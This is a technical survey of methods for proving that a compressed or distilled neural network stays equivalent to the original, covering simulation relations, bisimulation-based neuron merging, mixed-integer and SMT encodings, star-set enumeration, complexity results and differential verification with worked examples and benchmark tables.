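Although a simulation proof relates internal states, in general it requires no more than correct behaviour. He and colleagues prove that whenever a concrete data type refines an abstract one, one backward and one forward simulation together are enough to show it, though a single simulation may not be. Their proof first constructs a deterministic type with the same observable behaviour as the abstract one and links the two by a backward simulation. It then finds a forward simulation between this deterministic type and the concrete one. The result assumes that every operation has at least one possible outcome in every state, and that a backward simulation relates each concrete state to only finitely many abstract ones. If the abstract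 type is already deterministic, a forward simulation alone is enough.

Abadi and Lamport prove a similar theorem for systems that may run forever. They use a refinement mapping, which is a function that assigns a state of the specification to each state of the implementation. They give three reasons why no such function may exist even though the implementation is correct:

- The specification records history that the implementation has discarded. For example, the specification may contain a three-bit clock although the display shows only its lowest bit. An implementation that just alternates between 0 and 1 then has nothing from which to compute the other two bits.
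- The specification makes a choice earlier than it has to, as in the example of the ten values.
- The specification takes more steps than the implementation between visible changes.

Their remedy is to give the implementation auxiliary variables that do not affect its visible behaviour. History variables record the past, and prophecy variables predict future choices and can also insert extra steps in which nothing visible happens. With these additions, a refinement mapping exists whenever three hypotheses hold. The implementation's state machine must already enforce every safety property (a requirement that something bad never happens) that its specification contains. The specification must allow only finitely many internal states after any finite stretch of visible behaviour. And if the specification forbids a complete behaviour, the visible part together with some finite portion of the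 whole must be enough to show that it is forbidden. When the specification contains only safety properties, one can always write it in a form that meets the hypotheses.

Simulation is thus a method for proving observable correctness. In his review of Abadi and Lamport's report, Jim Saxe compares the task to that of a manufacturer who delivers a circuit sealed in epoxy. The circuit inside may differ from the one the customer ordered, as long as the customer cannot detect this from the wires. The theorems guarantee that a suitable relation exists, but not that it has a short description or that anyone can find it.

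### Layers as steps

To carry this over to neural networks, treat a layer as a step and the vector of activations after that layer as a state. Layers run once each, in a fixed order, so the relation can change from layer to layer. Write $f_k$ and $f'_k$ for the functions that layer $k$ of the original and replacement networks computes, and suppose for now that both have $L$ layers. A simulation proof of ε-equivalence on an input region $X$ then consists of relations $R_0, \dots, R_L$ such that

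$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{start:} && (x, x) \in R_0 \ \text{ for every } x \in X,\\
&\text{step:} && (h, h') \in R_{k-1} \ \Rightarrow\ (f_k(h),\, f'_k(h')) \in R_k,\\
&\text{output:} && (y, y') \in R_L \ \Rightarrow\ \|y - y'\| \le \varepsilon.
\end{aligned}
$$

Networks of this kind are deterministic, so forward simulation suffices. If one network has fewer layers, it can take steps that leave its state unchanged while the other computes its additional layers, much like the extra steps that Abadi and Lamport insert. When the neurons can be paired, a natural choice for $R_k$ is a limit on how far each neuron may differ from its partner. The bounds that differential verification computes can be read as limits of this kind.

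The hidden vectors $h$ and $h'$ can have different lengths, and unit 7 of one network need not correspond to unit 7 of the other. One unit of the replacement may represent several units of the original, as when compression merges units.

### Merging units that compute the same value

Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, gives a condition under which merging leaves the function exactly as it was. A bisimulation is a simulation that works in both directions. Prabhakar's version is a way of dividing the units of each layer into groups. Let $w_{sj}$ be the weight from unit $s$ to unit $j$ in the next layer. The pre-sum of unit $j$ from a group $G$ is the total weight it receives from that group:

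$$\text{PreSum}(G, j) = \sum_{s \in G} w_{sj}.$$

The grouping is a bisimulation if any two units in the same group have the same activation function, the same bias, and the same pre-sum from every group in the previous layer. The reduced network has one unit per group. Its weight from group $G$ to group $H$ is the pre-sum from $G$ shared by all units in $H$. Each input and output unit stays in its own group.

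Here is a small case, with all biases zero. The weights into its second hidden layer come from Prabhakar's own example, and the rest are invented for illustration:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), & h_2 &= \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\\
g_1 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + 3h_2), & g_2 &= \text{ReLU}(2h_1 + 2h_2),\\
y &= 5g_1 - 2g_2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two units have identical weights, so they form a group. The units $g_1$ and $g_2$ have different weights, but their pre-sums from that group are $1 + 3$ and $2 + 2$, both 4, so they form a group too. Merging gives

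$$h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}(4h), \qquad y = 3g.$$

For every input, $h_1 = h_2 = h$ by definition. Then $h_1 + 3h_2 = 4h$ and $2h_1 + 2h_2 = 4h$, so $g_1 = g_2 = g$. The two networks therefore give the same output, because $5g_1 - 2g_2 = 3g$. On the input $(3, 1)$, for instance, both networks have hidden-layer activations of 2 and then 8, and both output 24.

The general proof repeats this argument layer by layer. If the units within each group of one layer share a value, a unit in the next layer depends on those values only through its pre-sums. Units with equal pre-sums, biases and activation functions therefore also share a value. The simulation relation is that each merged unit has the same value as every unit it replaces.

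Finding the groups takes little computation. Prabhakar's algorithm starts with all the units of a layer in one group, separates those with different activation functions or biases, and keeps splitting groups until the pre-sums agree within each group. This yields the coarsest bisimulation, and so the smallest network that this kind of merging can produce. Checking a proposed grouping takes time proportional to the number of connections.

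Smaller equivalent networks may still exist. For example, $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(2x)$ equals $3\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, which needs only one hidden unit. The two original units have different incoming weights, so no bisimulation of Prabhakar's kind can merge them. A simulation relation can handle this case by relating the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ to the single value $h'$ when $h_1 = h'$ and $h_2 = 2h'$. The limitation therefore comes from how Prabhakar's bisimulation groups units and does not apply to simulation in general. Prabhakar describes this bisimulation as syntactic, meaning that it compares weights and not the functions they compute.

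In practice, ordinary training rarely produces exactly equal sums of weights, and Prabhakar acknowledges that exact merging removes few units from many networks. *Neural Networks Reduction via Lumping* also proposes a merging method that preserves the network's function exactly and needs no data or retraining. It starts from a similar idea for Markov chains, which model random processes.

### Merging units that nearly agree

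Prabhakar's approximate version allows biases and pre-sums within a group to differ by up to $\delta$. The reduced network then depends on which unit represents each group, and it no longer computes exactly the same function. There may also be no single best grouping. In Prabhakar's example, two units receive weights of 0.8 and 1.0, and a third is within 0.2 of the second but not of the first. With $\delta = 0.2$, the second unit can merge with either of the others, but the three cannot all merge into one group.

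Suppose each merged unit in one layer is within $\varepsilon$ of every unit it replaces. Then in the next layer each merged unit is within $\varepsilon'$ of the units it replaces, where

$$\varepsilon' = a\varepsilon + b, \qquad a = \lambda\, n\, w, \qquad b = \lambda\,(p\,M + 1)\,\delta.$$

Here $n$ is the number of units in the previous layer of the original network, $p$ is the number of groups they form, and $w$ is the largest absolute weight between the two layers. The number $\lambda$ limits how steeply the activation function can change, and equals 1 for ReLU. $M$ is the largest absolute activation in the previous layer. (Prabhakar takes $M$ from the original network, but the derivation multiplies $\delta$ by activations of the reduced one, so it is safer to use the larger of the two.)

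The term $a\varepsilon$ comes from errors in the merged unit's inputs. There are $n$ inputs in the original, each off by at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplied by a weight of at most $w$. The term $b$ is the new error from merging in the current layer. Each of the $p$ pre-sums can be off by $\delta$, an error that is multiplied by the corresponding activation, and the bias can be off by another $\delta$.

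Suppose a ReLU network has 5 inputs and 10 units in every hidden layer, merged into 5 pairs. The largest weight is 0.2, and no activation exceeds 1 in either network. With $\delta = 0.001$, $a = 10 \times 0.2 = 2$ and $b = (5 \times 1 + 1) \times 0.001 = 0.006$. The error starts at zero because the inputs are identical, and after $k$ layers the recursion gives $b\,(a^k - 1)/(a - 1)$.

| Layers | Bound with $\varepsilon' = a\varepsilon + b$ | Bound with $\varepsilon' = 2a\varepsilon + b$ |
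|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.126 |
| 5 | 0.186 | 2.046 |
| 10 | 6.138 | 2,097 |

After ten layers even the smaller bound is useless, because the activations themselves never exceed 1.

The last column follows Prabhakar's theorem for the whole network, which doubles the error between layers. It does so because the one-layer result assumes that units in a group are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and two units that are each within $\varepsilon'$ of the merged unit may be $2\varepsilon'$ apart. The doubling looks unnecessary, since the proof of the one-layer result uses only the distance from each unit to the merged unit. The paper's final formula also contains a misprint, with $(2/a)^k$ where the derivation gives $(2a)^k$. The theorem also replaces $M$ by a multiple of the largest input. This is valid for ReLU networks with zero biases but can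 fail otherwise, because a bias can produce activations even when the input is zero.

Some of the growth with depth is real. Let the first layer compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}((1 + \delta)x)$ for $x$ in $[0, 1]$, and let each later layer have two units that each add the two values from the layer before. If we merge each pair and keep the first unit's incoming weight, the error at $x = 1$ is $\delta$ in the second layer, $2\delta$ in the third and $4\delta$ in the fourth. This doubling exactly matches the factor $a = 2 \times 1$. The activations also double at each layer, so the relative error stays the same.

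The bound is probably far too pessimistic for most networks, because $a$ is computed as if every weight were as large as the largest, with no cancellation between positive and negative weights. If $a$ is below 1, the bound stays small at any depth, but a layer of 50 units, the width used in ACAS Xu, meets that condition only if every weight is below 0.02 in magnitude. Prabhakar reports no experiments and leaves the trade-off between size and error on real networks to future work.

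### An "approximate bisimulation" that relates only outputs

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, use almost the same name for something quite different. Their relation contains pairs of output vectors and says nothing about hidden states. Two networks are approximately bisimilar with precision $\varepsilon$ exactly when they are ε-equivalent. There is no step condition, and the proof does not have to say how any hidden layer of one network corresponds to any layer of the other. As printed, their definition of the error takes the largest precision at which the relation holds, which would be infinite, since networks that agree to within 0.1 also agree to within 1. The quantity they actually compute is the sensible one:

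$$\sup_{x \in X} \|f(x) - f'(x)\|.$$

One way to bound the error between two networks is to build a joined network that feeds the same input to both and subtracts their outputs in a final layer. If one network is shallower, it is padded with layers that pass its values on unchanged. An existing tool for single networks then computes the set of outputs that the joined network can produce, and the largest output gives the error bound.

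In their first experiment, they randomly generated a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 50 units each, then trained a replacement with two hidden layers of 10 units each on the original's inputs and outputs. The output bound was $\varepsilon = 26.1227$, about 4% of the plotted output range, which runs from $-900$ to $-300$. The replacement is a distilled network, so its 20 hidden units have no known pairing with the original's 250, and the method does not require one. The case is otherwise easy, because the networks have a single input and a single output.

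They also compressed 27 of the ACAS Xu networks from six hidden layers of 50 units to two of 10, and used the replacements to check a safety property of the originals. If the replacement's outputs stay more than $\varepsilon$ away from every unsafe output, the original must be safe. This proved 18 of the networks safe. Of the other nine, three were unsafe, and six were safe but had too large an $\varepsilon$. Among the safe networks, the proof succeeded for every one with $\varepsilon$ up to 0.0254 and failed for every one with $\varepsilon$ of 0.0369 or more.

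Xiang and Shao report a significant saving in time. For one network, the check fell from 29 seconds to about a third of a second. But the nine undecided networks still need the full check, and they include the slowest ones. The published times add up to about 2,238 seconds for the 27 original networks. Checking all the replacements first and then the nine undecided originals takes about 1,805 seconds, a saving of about 19%. These times do not appear to include computing $\varepsilon$, which requires analysing a joined network that contains the whole original. The approach makes more sense if one bound can be used for many properties.

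### Merging units on a limited input region

Several other merging methods do not require units to agree on every input. *DeepAbstract* (2020) merges ReLU units whose activations are close on a dataset. It keeps one unit and its incoming weights, and adds the other unit's outgoing weights to the kept unit's, which is the same arithmetic as in Prabhakar's construction. Closeness on a dataset does not prove closeness on other inputs, so the merge needs a separate error bound to be sound. Some newer methods have no such bound. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges units whose activations are similar on a sample of inputs, and *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) evaluates merged networks by test accuracy.

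In ReLU networks, some units can be merged exactly within a given input region. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) looks for units that are always active or always inactive throughout the region. Removing an always-inactive unit doesn't change the network's output there. Always-active units are linear, so if one unit's incoming weights are a linear combination of the others', its output is the same combination of their outputs, up to a constant. That unit can then be removed by adjusting the next layer's weights and biases. On a region where $x$ is positive, this method can merge $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(2x)$, the pair that exact bisimulation could not merge. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) uses the same two operations to shrink a network before verification.

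Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, allow merging with an error and keep track of that error as the network runs. They compute an interval for each unit's output over the input region and collect the units whose intervals all lie within a tolerance of some common value. These units disappear, and the next layer's biases become intervals that contain everything the missing units could have contributed. Suppose three units always output between 0.98 and 1, and a unit in the next layer receives them with weights 2, $-1$ and 0.5. Their total contribution lies in

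$$2\,[0.98, 1] - [0.98, 1] + 0.5\,[0.98, 1] = [1.45, 1.52],$$

so the verifier deletes the three units and adds this interval to the bias. At every layer, the original's activations lie within the set of values computed for the reduced network. This containment is a simulation relation, and it works in one direction, since proving the reduced network safe proves the original safe. The reduced network exists mainly as an aid to verification. To get an ordinary network that a device could run, one would have to pick a single bias from each interval (1.485 in the example, with an error of at most 0.035) and bound the effect of that choice on the later layers.

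On handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.01, the reduced networks kept between 5% and 15% of the neurons and could still be used to verify every image tested. Ladner and Althoff report that an earlier method, which clusters neurons by their behaviour on a dataset, kept 80–90% of them when it had to provide formal bounds. A larger tolerance removes more neurons but loosens the bounds. The table gives their results for networks with six layers of 200 neurons, averaged over 100 images.

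| Allowed change per pixel | Tolerance for merging | Sigmoid network: neurons left, images verified | ReLU network: neurons left, images verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 24%, 69% | 55%, 76% |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 37%, 99% | 55%, 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.001 | 51%, 100% | 56%, 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 13%, 98% | 31%, 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 28%, 100% | 28%, 100% |

The tolerance matters a good deal for sigmoid units, whose outputs tend to cluster near 0 and 1. It barely affects how many ReLU units remain, presumably because most of those removed are inactive throughout the region. A smaller region lets the verifier remove more ReLU units, since more of them stay inactive. Cutting the allowed change per pixel from 0.005 to 0.001 roughly halves the number of neurons left. The reduced network is valid only within the region for which the verifier built it, so an input outside that region generally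 needs a new reduction.

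## Checking two networks as one joined problem

If only the outputs matter, a verifier can treat the two networks as a single larger one that outputs their difference, like the joined network of Xiang and Shao. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the hidden vectors of the two networks after $k-1$ layers. The next hidden layer of the joined network then applies a ReLU to

$$\begin{pmatrix} W_k & 0 \\ 0 & W'_k \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} h \\ h' \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} b_k \\ b'_k \end{pmatrix}.$$

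The zero blocks prevent units of $f$ from feeding units of $f'$, and vice versa. The two networks are ε-equivalent on $X$ in the Chebyshev norm if every output of the joined network stays between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for every input in $X$. Existing verifiers can check this condition because it is a property of a single network.

The construction does not require pairing the units of $f$ with those of $f'$. Shuffling the hidden units of $f'$ would only reorder the variables. The vectors $h$ and $h'$ can have different lengths, and the networks can have different depths. The layers that pad a shallower network can include ReLUs, because its hidden values are never negative and ReLUs leave them unchanged. A method that writes the networks as constraints does not need this padding, since the two sets of constraints share only the input variables.

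### Searching for the largest difference

Kleine Büning and colleagues turn the comparison into a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The layers' weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Let $s$ be the input to a ReLU and $y$ its output, and suppose $m \le s \le M$ throughout the region, with $m < 0 < M$. A variable $z$ that can only be 0 or 1 records whether the neuron is active:

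$$
\begin{aligned}
y &\ge 0, & s &\le Mz, & y &\le Mz,\\
y &\ge s, & s &\ge m(1-z), & y &\le s - m(1-z).
\end{aligned}
$$

If $z = 0$, the constraints force $s \le 0$ and $y = 0$. If $z = 1$, they force $s \ge 0$ and $y = s$. Tight values of $m$ and $M$ help because a neuron that is always active or always inactive in the region needs no such variable. Kleine Büning and colleagues compute these values using interval arithmetic and smaller programs that cover a few layers at a time.

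The full query is then

$$\max_{x \in X}\ d \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad y = f(x), \quad y' = f'(x), \quad d = \|y - y'\|,$$

where the first two constraints stand for the encodings of the two networks. The networks are ε-equivalent exactly when the maximum is at most $\varepsilon$. One could instead add the constraint $d > \varepsilon$ and ask only whether any input satisfies it. Maximizing has the advantage of showing how badly the networks disagree.

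To solve the program, a solver typically starts by letting each $z$ take any value between 0 and 1. The result is an ordinary linear program, which is fast to solve but overestimates the maximum. The solver then picks one $z$, solves the program with it fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and repeats this with further variables until the estimates are good enough. For the earlier pair $\text{ReLU}(2.1x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(2x)$ on $[-1, 1]$, relaxing both $z$ variables gives a maximum of 1.05 for the first output minus the second, at $x = 0$. Fixing the first neuron as inactive makes its output 0, so the difference is at most 0. Fixing it as active gives $x \ge 0$ and an output of exactly $2.1x$, while the second output is at least $2x$, so the difference is at most 0.1. This single split therefore gives the exact maximum, 0.1.

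Top-1 equivalence takes more variables, because the program must identify the original's highest-scoring class before it can measure how far $f'$ ranks another class above it. These programs also cannot contain strict inequalities, so to rule out ties, Kleine Büning and colleagues require the original's top score to exceed the others by a small fixed amount. Their proof therefore does not cover inputs where the original's top two scores are closer than that.

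### How hard the problem is

In 2021, Teuber and colleagues proved that checking ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a "no" answer has a short certificate that is quick to check. The certificate lists whether each neuron is active or inactive at a violating input. With those states fixed, both networks are linear, and a linear program can find such an input. The 2021 proof instead used the violating input itself as the certificate, but did not guarantee that it could be written in few enough digits. Teuber and colleagues repaired this step in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, using an argument by Sälzer and Lange.

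The other half of the result shows that a fast equivalence checker would solve a problem already known to be hard. Given a network $N$ and a list of linear constraints on its input and output, that problem is to decide whether any input satisfies them all. Let $v(x)$ be the largest amount by which $x$ violates a constraint, which is zero or negative if $x$ satisfies every one. The original network is $N$ itself, and the replacement adds to its outputs the quantity

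$$d^*(x) = \max\bigl(0,\ 2\varepsilon - \max(0,\ v(x) + \varepsilon)\bigr).$$

ReLUs can compute all of this, because $\max(a, b) = a + \max(0, b - a)$. If $x$ satisfies every constraint, the inner maximum is at most $\varepsilon$ and $d^*$ is at least $\varepsilon$. If $x$ violates any constraint, $d^*$ is less than $\varepsilon$. The two networks therefore differ by at least $\varepsilon$ exactly when $x$ satisfies every constraint, so a proof that they always differ by less than $\varepsilon$ also proves that no input satisfies all the constraints.

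For Top-1 equivalence, the 2024 proof uses only two classes. The original network's scores are the first output of $N$ plus 1 and the same output minus 1, so the first class always wins. The replacement's scores are $v(x)$ and $-v(x)$, so the second class wins exactly when $v(x)$ is negative, meaning $x$ strictly satisfies every constraint. A tie in the replacement does not count as a disagreement here, so the reduction works only for strict constraints, and Teuber and colleagues first had to prove that the single-network problem with strict constraints is also hard. They also prove that δ-Top-1 equivalence is at least as hard. The certificate argument does not apply to δ-Top-1 equivalence, because a linear program cannot express softmax exactly.

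Therefore, unless P = NP, no complete method can be fast on every pair of networks. The worst case remains hard even when the two networks are similar. In the first reduction, the replacement contains an exact copy of the original, and the outputs never differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. The difficulty comes from $N$ and its constraints, which are constructed in the hardness proof to encode a logical puzzle. The added units only make the outputs differ by $\varepsilon$ or more on inputs that solve the puzzle. Networks trained on real data are not built to encode such puzzles, and pruning and quantization do not add units that test for a solution, so the theorems are little help in predicting how long it will take to check a given compressed classifier.

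For a real pair, the time depends more on how many neurons are unstable in the region and how many inputs the networks have. Fifty hidden units have $2^{50}$ possible combinations of states, about $10^{15}$. But if they are all in one layer with five inputs, their boundaries are flat cuts that divide the five-dimensional input space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, each with one combination of states. Deeper networks can produce more pieces, but low-dimensional inputs still tend to help.

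### What an SMT solver can manage

Eleftheriadis and colleagues wrote both networks as one logical formula. Each ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$ becomes

$$(z \ge 0 \,\wedge\, h = z)\ \vee\ (z < 0 \,\wedge\, h = 0),$$

and the last part of the formula states that the two outputs are not equivalent. They gave the formula to Z3, an SMT solver, which decides whether a formula that mixes logic and arithmetic has a solution. A solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the networks are equivalent.

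Their main experiment compared networks with one hidden layer to networks with two. The networks take ten bits as input and detect whether three or more consecutive bits are 1. Z3 ran on a laptop with a limit of ten minutes per query.

| Hidden units, first network | Hidden units, second network | Manhattan norm, $\varepsilon = 5$ | Chebyshev norm, $\varepsilon = 10$ | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
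| 10 | 5 + 5 | proved, 35 s | proved, 48 s | counterexample, 0.23 s |
| 20 | 10 + 10 | counterexample, 0.20 s | proved, 157 s | counterexample, 0.4 s |
| 35 | 15 + 15 | proved, 385 s | proved, 531 s | proved, 182 s |
| 50 | 20 + 20 | counterexample, 245 s | timeout | counterexample, 86 s |
| 100 | 30 + 30 | timeout | out of memory | counterexample, 240 s |

For three larger pairs, Z3 answered only one more of these queries, again with a counterexample, so the largest pair with a proof has 65 hidden units in total. Eleftheriadis and colleagues chose very loose tolerances because the networks' raw scores are not scaled to a common range, but a bound of 5 or 10 on those scores is weak evidence about the decisions. If only genuine bit strings count as inputs, there are just 1,024, and running both networks on each would settle every query in the table almost immediately.

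On MNIST images, with 784 inputs, the solver proved no equivalences. It found counterexamples for all but one of the queries on five pairs of networks, and ran out of memory on the remaining one. Another test compared three versions of a lane-keeping controller, saved after 30, 35 and 40 rounds of training. Z3 showed within two seconds that no two were identical, but it could not decide in ten minutes whether their steering outputs always stayed within 0.5 of each other, about a quarter of the output range. Counterexamples usually came much faster than proofs, as expected, since a single input is enough to refute equivalence.

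Another test compared an MNIST network with ten hidden units to copies with one or two weights changed. With one weight changed, Z3 proved the two output bounds in 30 seconds each but timed out on Top-1 equivalence. With two of the 7,960 parameters changed, it timed out on every check. The timeouts probably reflect how a general-purpose solver handles such formulas, since worst-case hardness can hardly explain them. Two changed weights affect at most two hidden units, so the pair has at most 12 distinct hidden units and 4,096 combinations of their states, each of which can be settled with small linear programs.

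### Following regions through both networks

Geometric path enumeration, which Teuber and colleagues extended to two networks in 2021, cuts the input region into pieces on which both networks are linear. It represents each piece as a star set,

$$\{\,c + G\alpha \mid \alpha \in P\,\},$$

where $c$ is a centre, $G$ is a matrix of directions and $P$ is a set of allowed coefficient vectors $\alpha$, defined by linear constraints. A layer's weights turn $c$ into $Wc + b$ and $G$ into $WG$, with no loss of precision. If a ReLU's input can have either sign, the method splits the set in two by adding a constraint to $P$, one for each sign.

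Joining the networks in the usual way would make the matrices larger, and padding the shallower network would cancel the benefit of its being small. Teuber and colleagues therefore run the networks one after the other. When a piece reaches the end of $f$, they keep its constraints on $\alpha$, go back to the input, and send the same piece through $f'$, which may split it further. Each final piece then has outputs $c_1 + G_1\alpha$ for $f$ and $c_2 + G_2\alpha$ for $f'$, where the same $\alpha$ stands for the same input. The difference is

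$$(c_1 - c_2) + (G_1 - G_2)\,\alpha,$$

and a linear program finds its largest value on the piece.

In the running example, $\text{ReLU}(2.1x)$ splits $[-1, 1]$ at 0, and $\text{ReLU}(2x)$ then needs no further split. If the second neuron were $\text{ReLU}(2x - 0.02)$, its boundary would lie at 0.01, and the method would have to handle the sliver between 0 and 0.01 separately. Networks with nearly equal weights produce many such slivers, which add work and cause numerical errors. Teuber and colleagues saw one solver return very different maxima for the same problem, depending on the queries it had run before. They now use an exact solver to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it, and they recommend differential verification instead for networks that differ only by rounding.

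Exact splitting took a total of 54,390 seconds on the nine benchmarks. The improved version first encloses ReLU outputs in slightly larger sets and splits only if the proof fails, which cut the total to 2,489 seconds. The total fell to 1,553 seconds when the method also approximated the linear programs and estimated from the previous piece how many splits the next would need. A simulated run that always stopped splitting at the right point took 635 seconds, so better estimates could still save more than half the time.

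### Student networks

The same 2021 paper has the most useful evidence on replacements whose architecture differs from the original's. Teuber and colleagues used two ACAS Xu networks to make two retrained versions with the original architecture and two smaller students. Their digit classifiers, which take 8-by-8-pixel images as input, also differ in structure. Kleine Büning and colleagues' tool had previously worked on pairs of such classifiers with 84 ReLU units in total. The table compares that tool with the improved star-set method, with each run limited to three hours.

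| Benchmark | Property | Star sets | Mixed-integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1, student | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 85 s | timeout |
| ACAS Xu 2, student | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 109 s | 320 s |
| ACAS Xu 1, retrained | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 167 s | timeout |
| ACAS Xu 2, retrained | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 327 s | timeout |
| Digits, large | $\varepsilon = 15$ | 36 s | 20 s |
| Digits, small | Top-1 | 14 s | 3.5 s |
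| Digits, medium | Top-1 | 95 s | 3.9 s |
| Digits, large | Top-1 | 13 s | 26 s |
| Digits, larger | Top-1 | 707 s | 386 s |

Both student networks were thus shown to be within 0.05 of their teachers on the regions tested, by proofs that used no relation between the hidden layers. The results do not show how much of the input space such proofs can cover, because Teuber and colleagues trained the networks to be likely to agree in some places and then chose a region for each benchmark that was hard for their exact method. Because the regions differed, the students' shorter times may not be due only to their smaller size. For the second student, the property was false at a tighter tolerance of 0.005.

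Star sets did better on ACAS Xu, which has 5 inputs, and the mixed-integer program did better on four of the five digit benchmarks, which have 64 inputs. Teuber and colleagues suspect that the larger input dimension slows the linear programs in their star-set method. Both methods also searched for counterexamples near each of 900 inputs on which the networks were known to differ. Within two minutes, star sets found one in 890 cases and the mixed-integer program in 305, or in 315 without its slow first step of tightening the neuron bounds.

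### A network against its own copy

The methods described so far can analyze each neuron exactly. Many verifiers for single networks rely mainly on approximate bounds, and these verifiers work poorly on joined networks. Paulsen and colleagues showed this by joining a network to an exact copy of itself, so the true difference is zero for every input. DeepPoly cannot prove a small bound on this difference, however long it runs. ReluVal, which uses symbolic intervals and splits the input region, timed out after several hours.

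Two copies of $\text{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-1, 1]$ are enough to show the cause. The tightest linear upper bound on the first output is $(x + 1)/2$, and the second output is at least $\max(0, x)$. At $x = 0$ these bounds allow a difference of 0.5. Each bound is correct for its own copy, but together they omit that the two outputs are equal. Later layers multiply the error by their weights and add new errors of the same kind. Joining the networks preserves the shared input at first, but this may tighten the result only slightly. In a two-input example from Paulsen and colleagues, subtracting separately computed output ranges gives $[-25.76, 22.93]$, and running ReluVal on the joined network gives $[-21.36, 19.13]$, which is only about 17% narrower.

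Splitting the input region at 0 would remove the error in the one-input case, but with more inputs, splitting usually cannot remove it completely. For example, consider two copies of $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ on the square where both inputs lie between $-1$ and 1. The neuron changes state along the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$, and some of the smaller squares straddle that line however finely the region is divided. A straddling square of side $h$ leaves an error of $h/2$, so proving a bound of 0.05 takes 20 squares of side 0.1 along the diagonal. Halving the bound doubles the number of these squares. With five inputs, the boundary is four-dimensional, so halving the bound multiplies the number of boxes by about 16.

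Splitting on neuron states avoids this. Once a solver assumes that the first copy of a neuron is active, the constraint $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ also determines the state of the second. In the experiments by Eleftheriadis and colleagues, Z3 took eight to nine minutes to prove that one-hidden-layer networks with 2,000 units were equivalent to identical copies of themselves. It presumably recognizes the repeated expressions, which would explain why changing just two weights made it fail.

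### Are general verifiers now good enough?

In *Approximate Conformance Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Habeeb and Prabhakar (2024) also join the two networks into one, which reduces ε-equivalence to checking which outputs the joined network can reach. They compare how well several existing tools suit this problem. In *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, they and Gupta apply the same reduction to two networks that control the same physical system.

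*Revisiting Differential Verification* treats the 2024 paper as a challenge to the view that general verifiers are inefficient on joined networks, and tests that view on pruned versions of ACAS Xu and MNIST networks. Marabou is a solver-based verifier for single networks, and α,β-CROWN combines fast approximate bounds with splitting. The table shows how many ε-equivalence queries each tool settled, except the specialized tool that *Revisiting Differential Verification* introduces.

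| Tool | ACAS Xu: proofs | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | MNIST: proofs | MNIST: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| Star sets | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| Mixed-integer program | 16 | 3 | not reported | not reported |

General verifiers have thus overtaken the two older tools built for equivalence checking without a neuron pairing. The failure of ReluVal and DeepPoly in 2020 is no longer a good guide to what can be proved with a joined network. Teuber and colleagues nevertheless conclude that tailored tools still outperform general verifiers, because their own tool, VeryDiff, proved 150 and 352 of these properties by tracking differences between paired neurons.

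The paper limits that conclusion to networks with similar weights, such as its pruned networks, which have a natural pairing. A student with a different architecture has no such pairing, so the relevant comparison is between α,β-CROWN and the star-set method on pairs like those of 2021. The 2024 experiments do not include that comparison. *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (2024) does include distilled networks. It proves one-way relations between the decisions of two classifiers on small regions, and its tests cover image recognition and medical recordings of epilepsy and irregular heartbeats.

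## Differential verification with paired neurons

Differential verification bounds the difference between each hidden neuron and its partner in the other network, then uses these bounds to compute the corresponding bounds for the next layer. Most verifiers that work on a joined network instead bound the hidden values of each half and subtract only at the output, after the errors in those bounds have grown. Differential verification requires a neuron pairing, which edge pruning and quantization provide automatically.

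### Carrying a difference through a layer

Paulsen and colleagues introduced the approach in ReluDiff, a tool for two networks that have the same layers and widths but different weights. Let a hidden unit have the value $a$ in the original and $a'$ in the replacement, and let $w$ and $w'$ be the weights on its connection to some unit in the next layer. The contributions to that unit are $wa$ and $w'a'$. Adding and subtracting $w'a$ gives

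$$w'a' - wa = w'(a' - a) + (w' - w)\,a.$$

To get the difference between the inputs of two paired neurons, ReluDiff adds up two terms for each incoming connection. The first is the difference between the preceding paired neurons times the new weight, and the second is the preceding neuron's original value times the change in the weight. If the networks have biases, ReluDiff also adds the change in bias.

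When compression changes the weights only slightly, the second term stays small even if $a$ has a wide range. For example, if $a$ lies between 0 and 10 and its weight changes from 2.1 to 2, the term's magnitude is at most 1. For a network and its exact copy, both terms are zero at every layer, so one pass of ReluDiff proves the equivalence that DeepPoly and ReluVal failed to prove.

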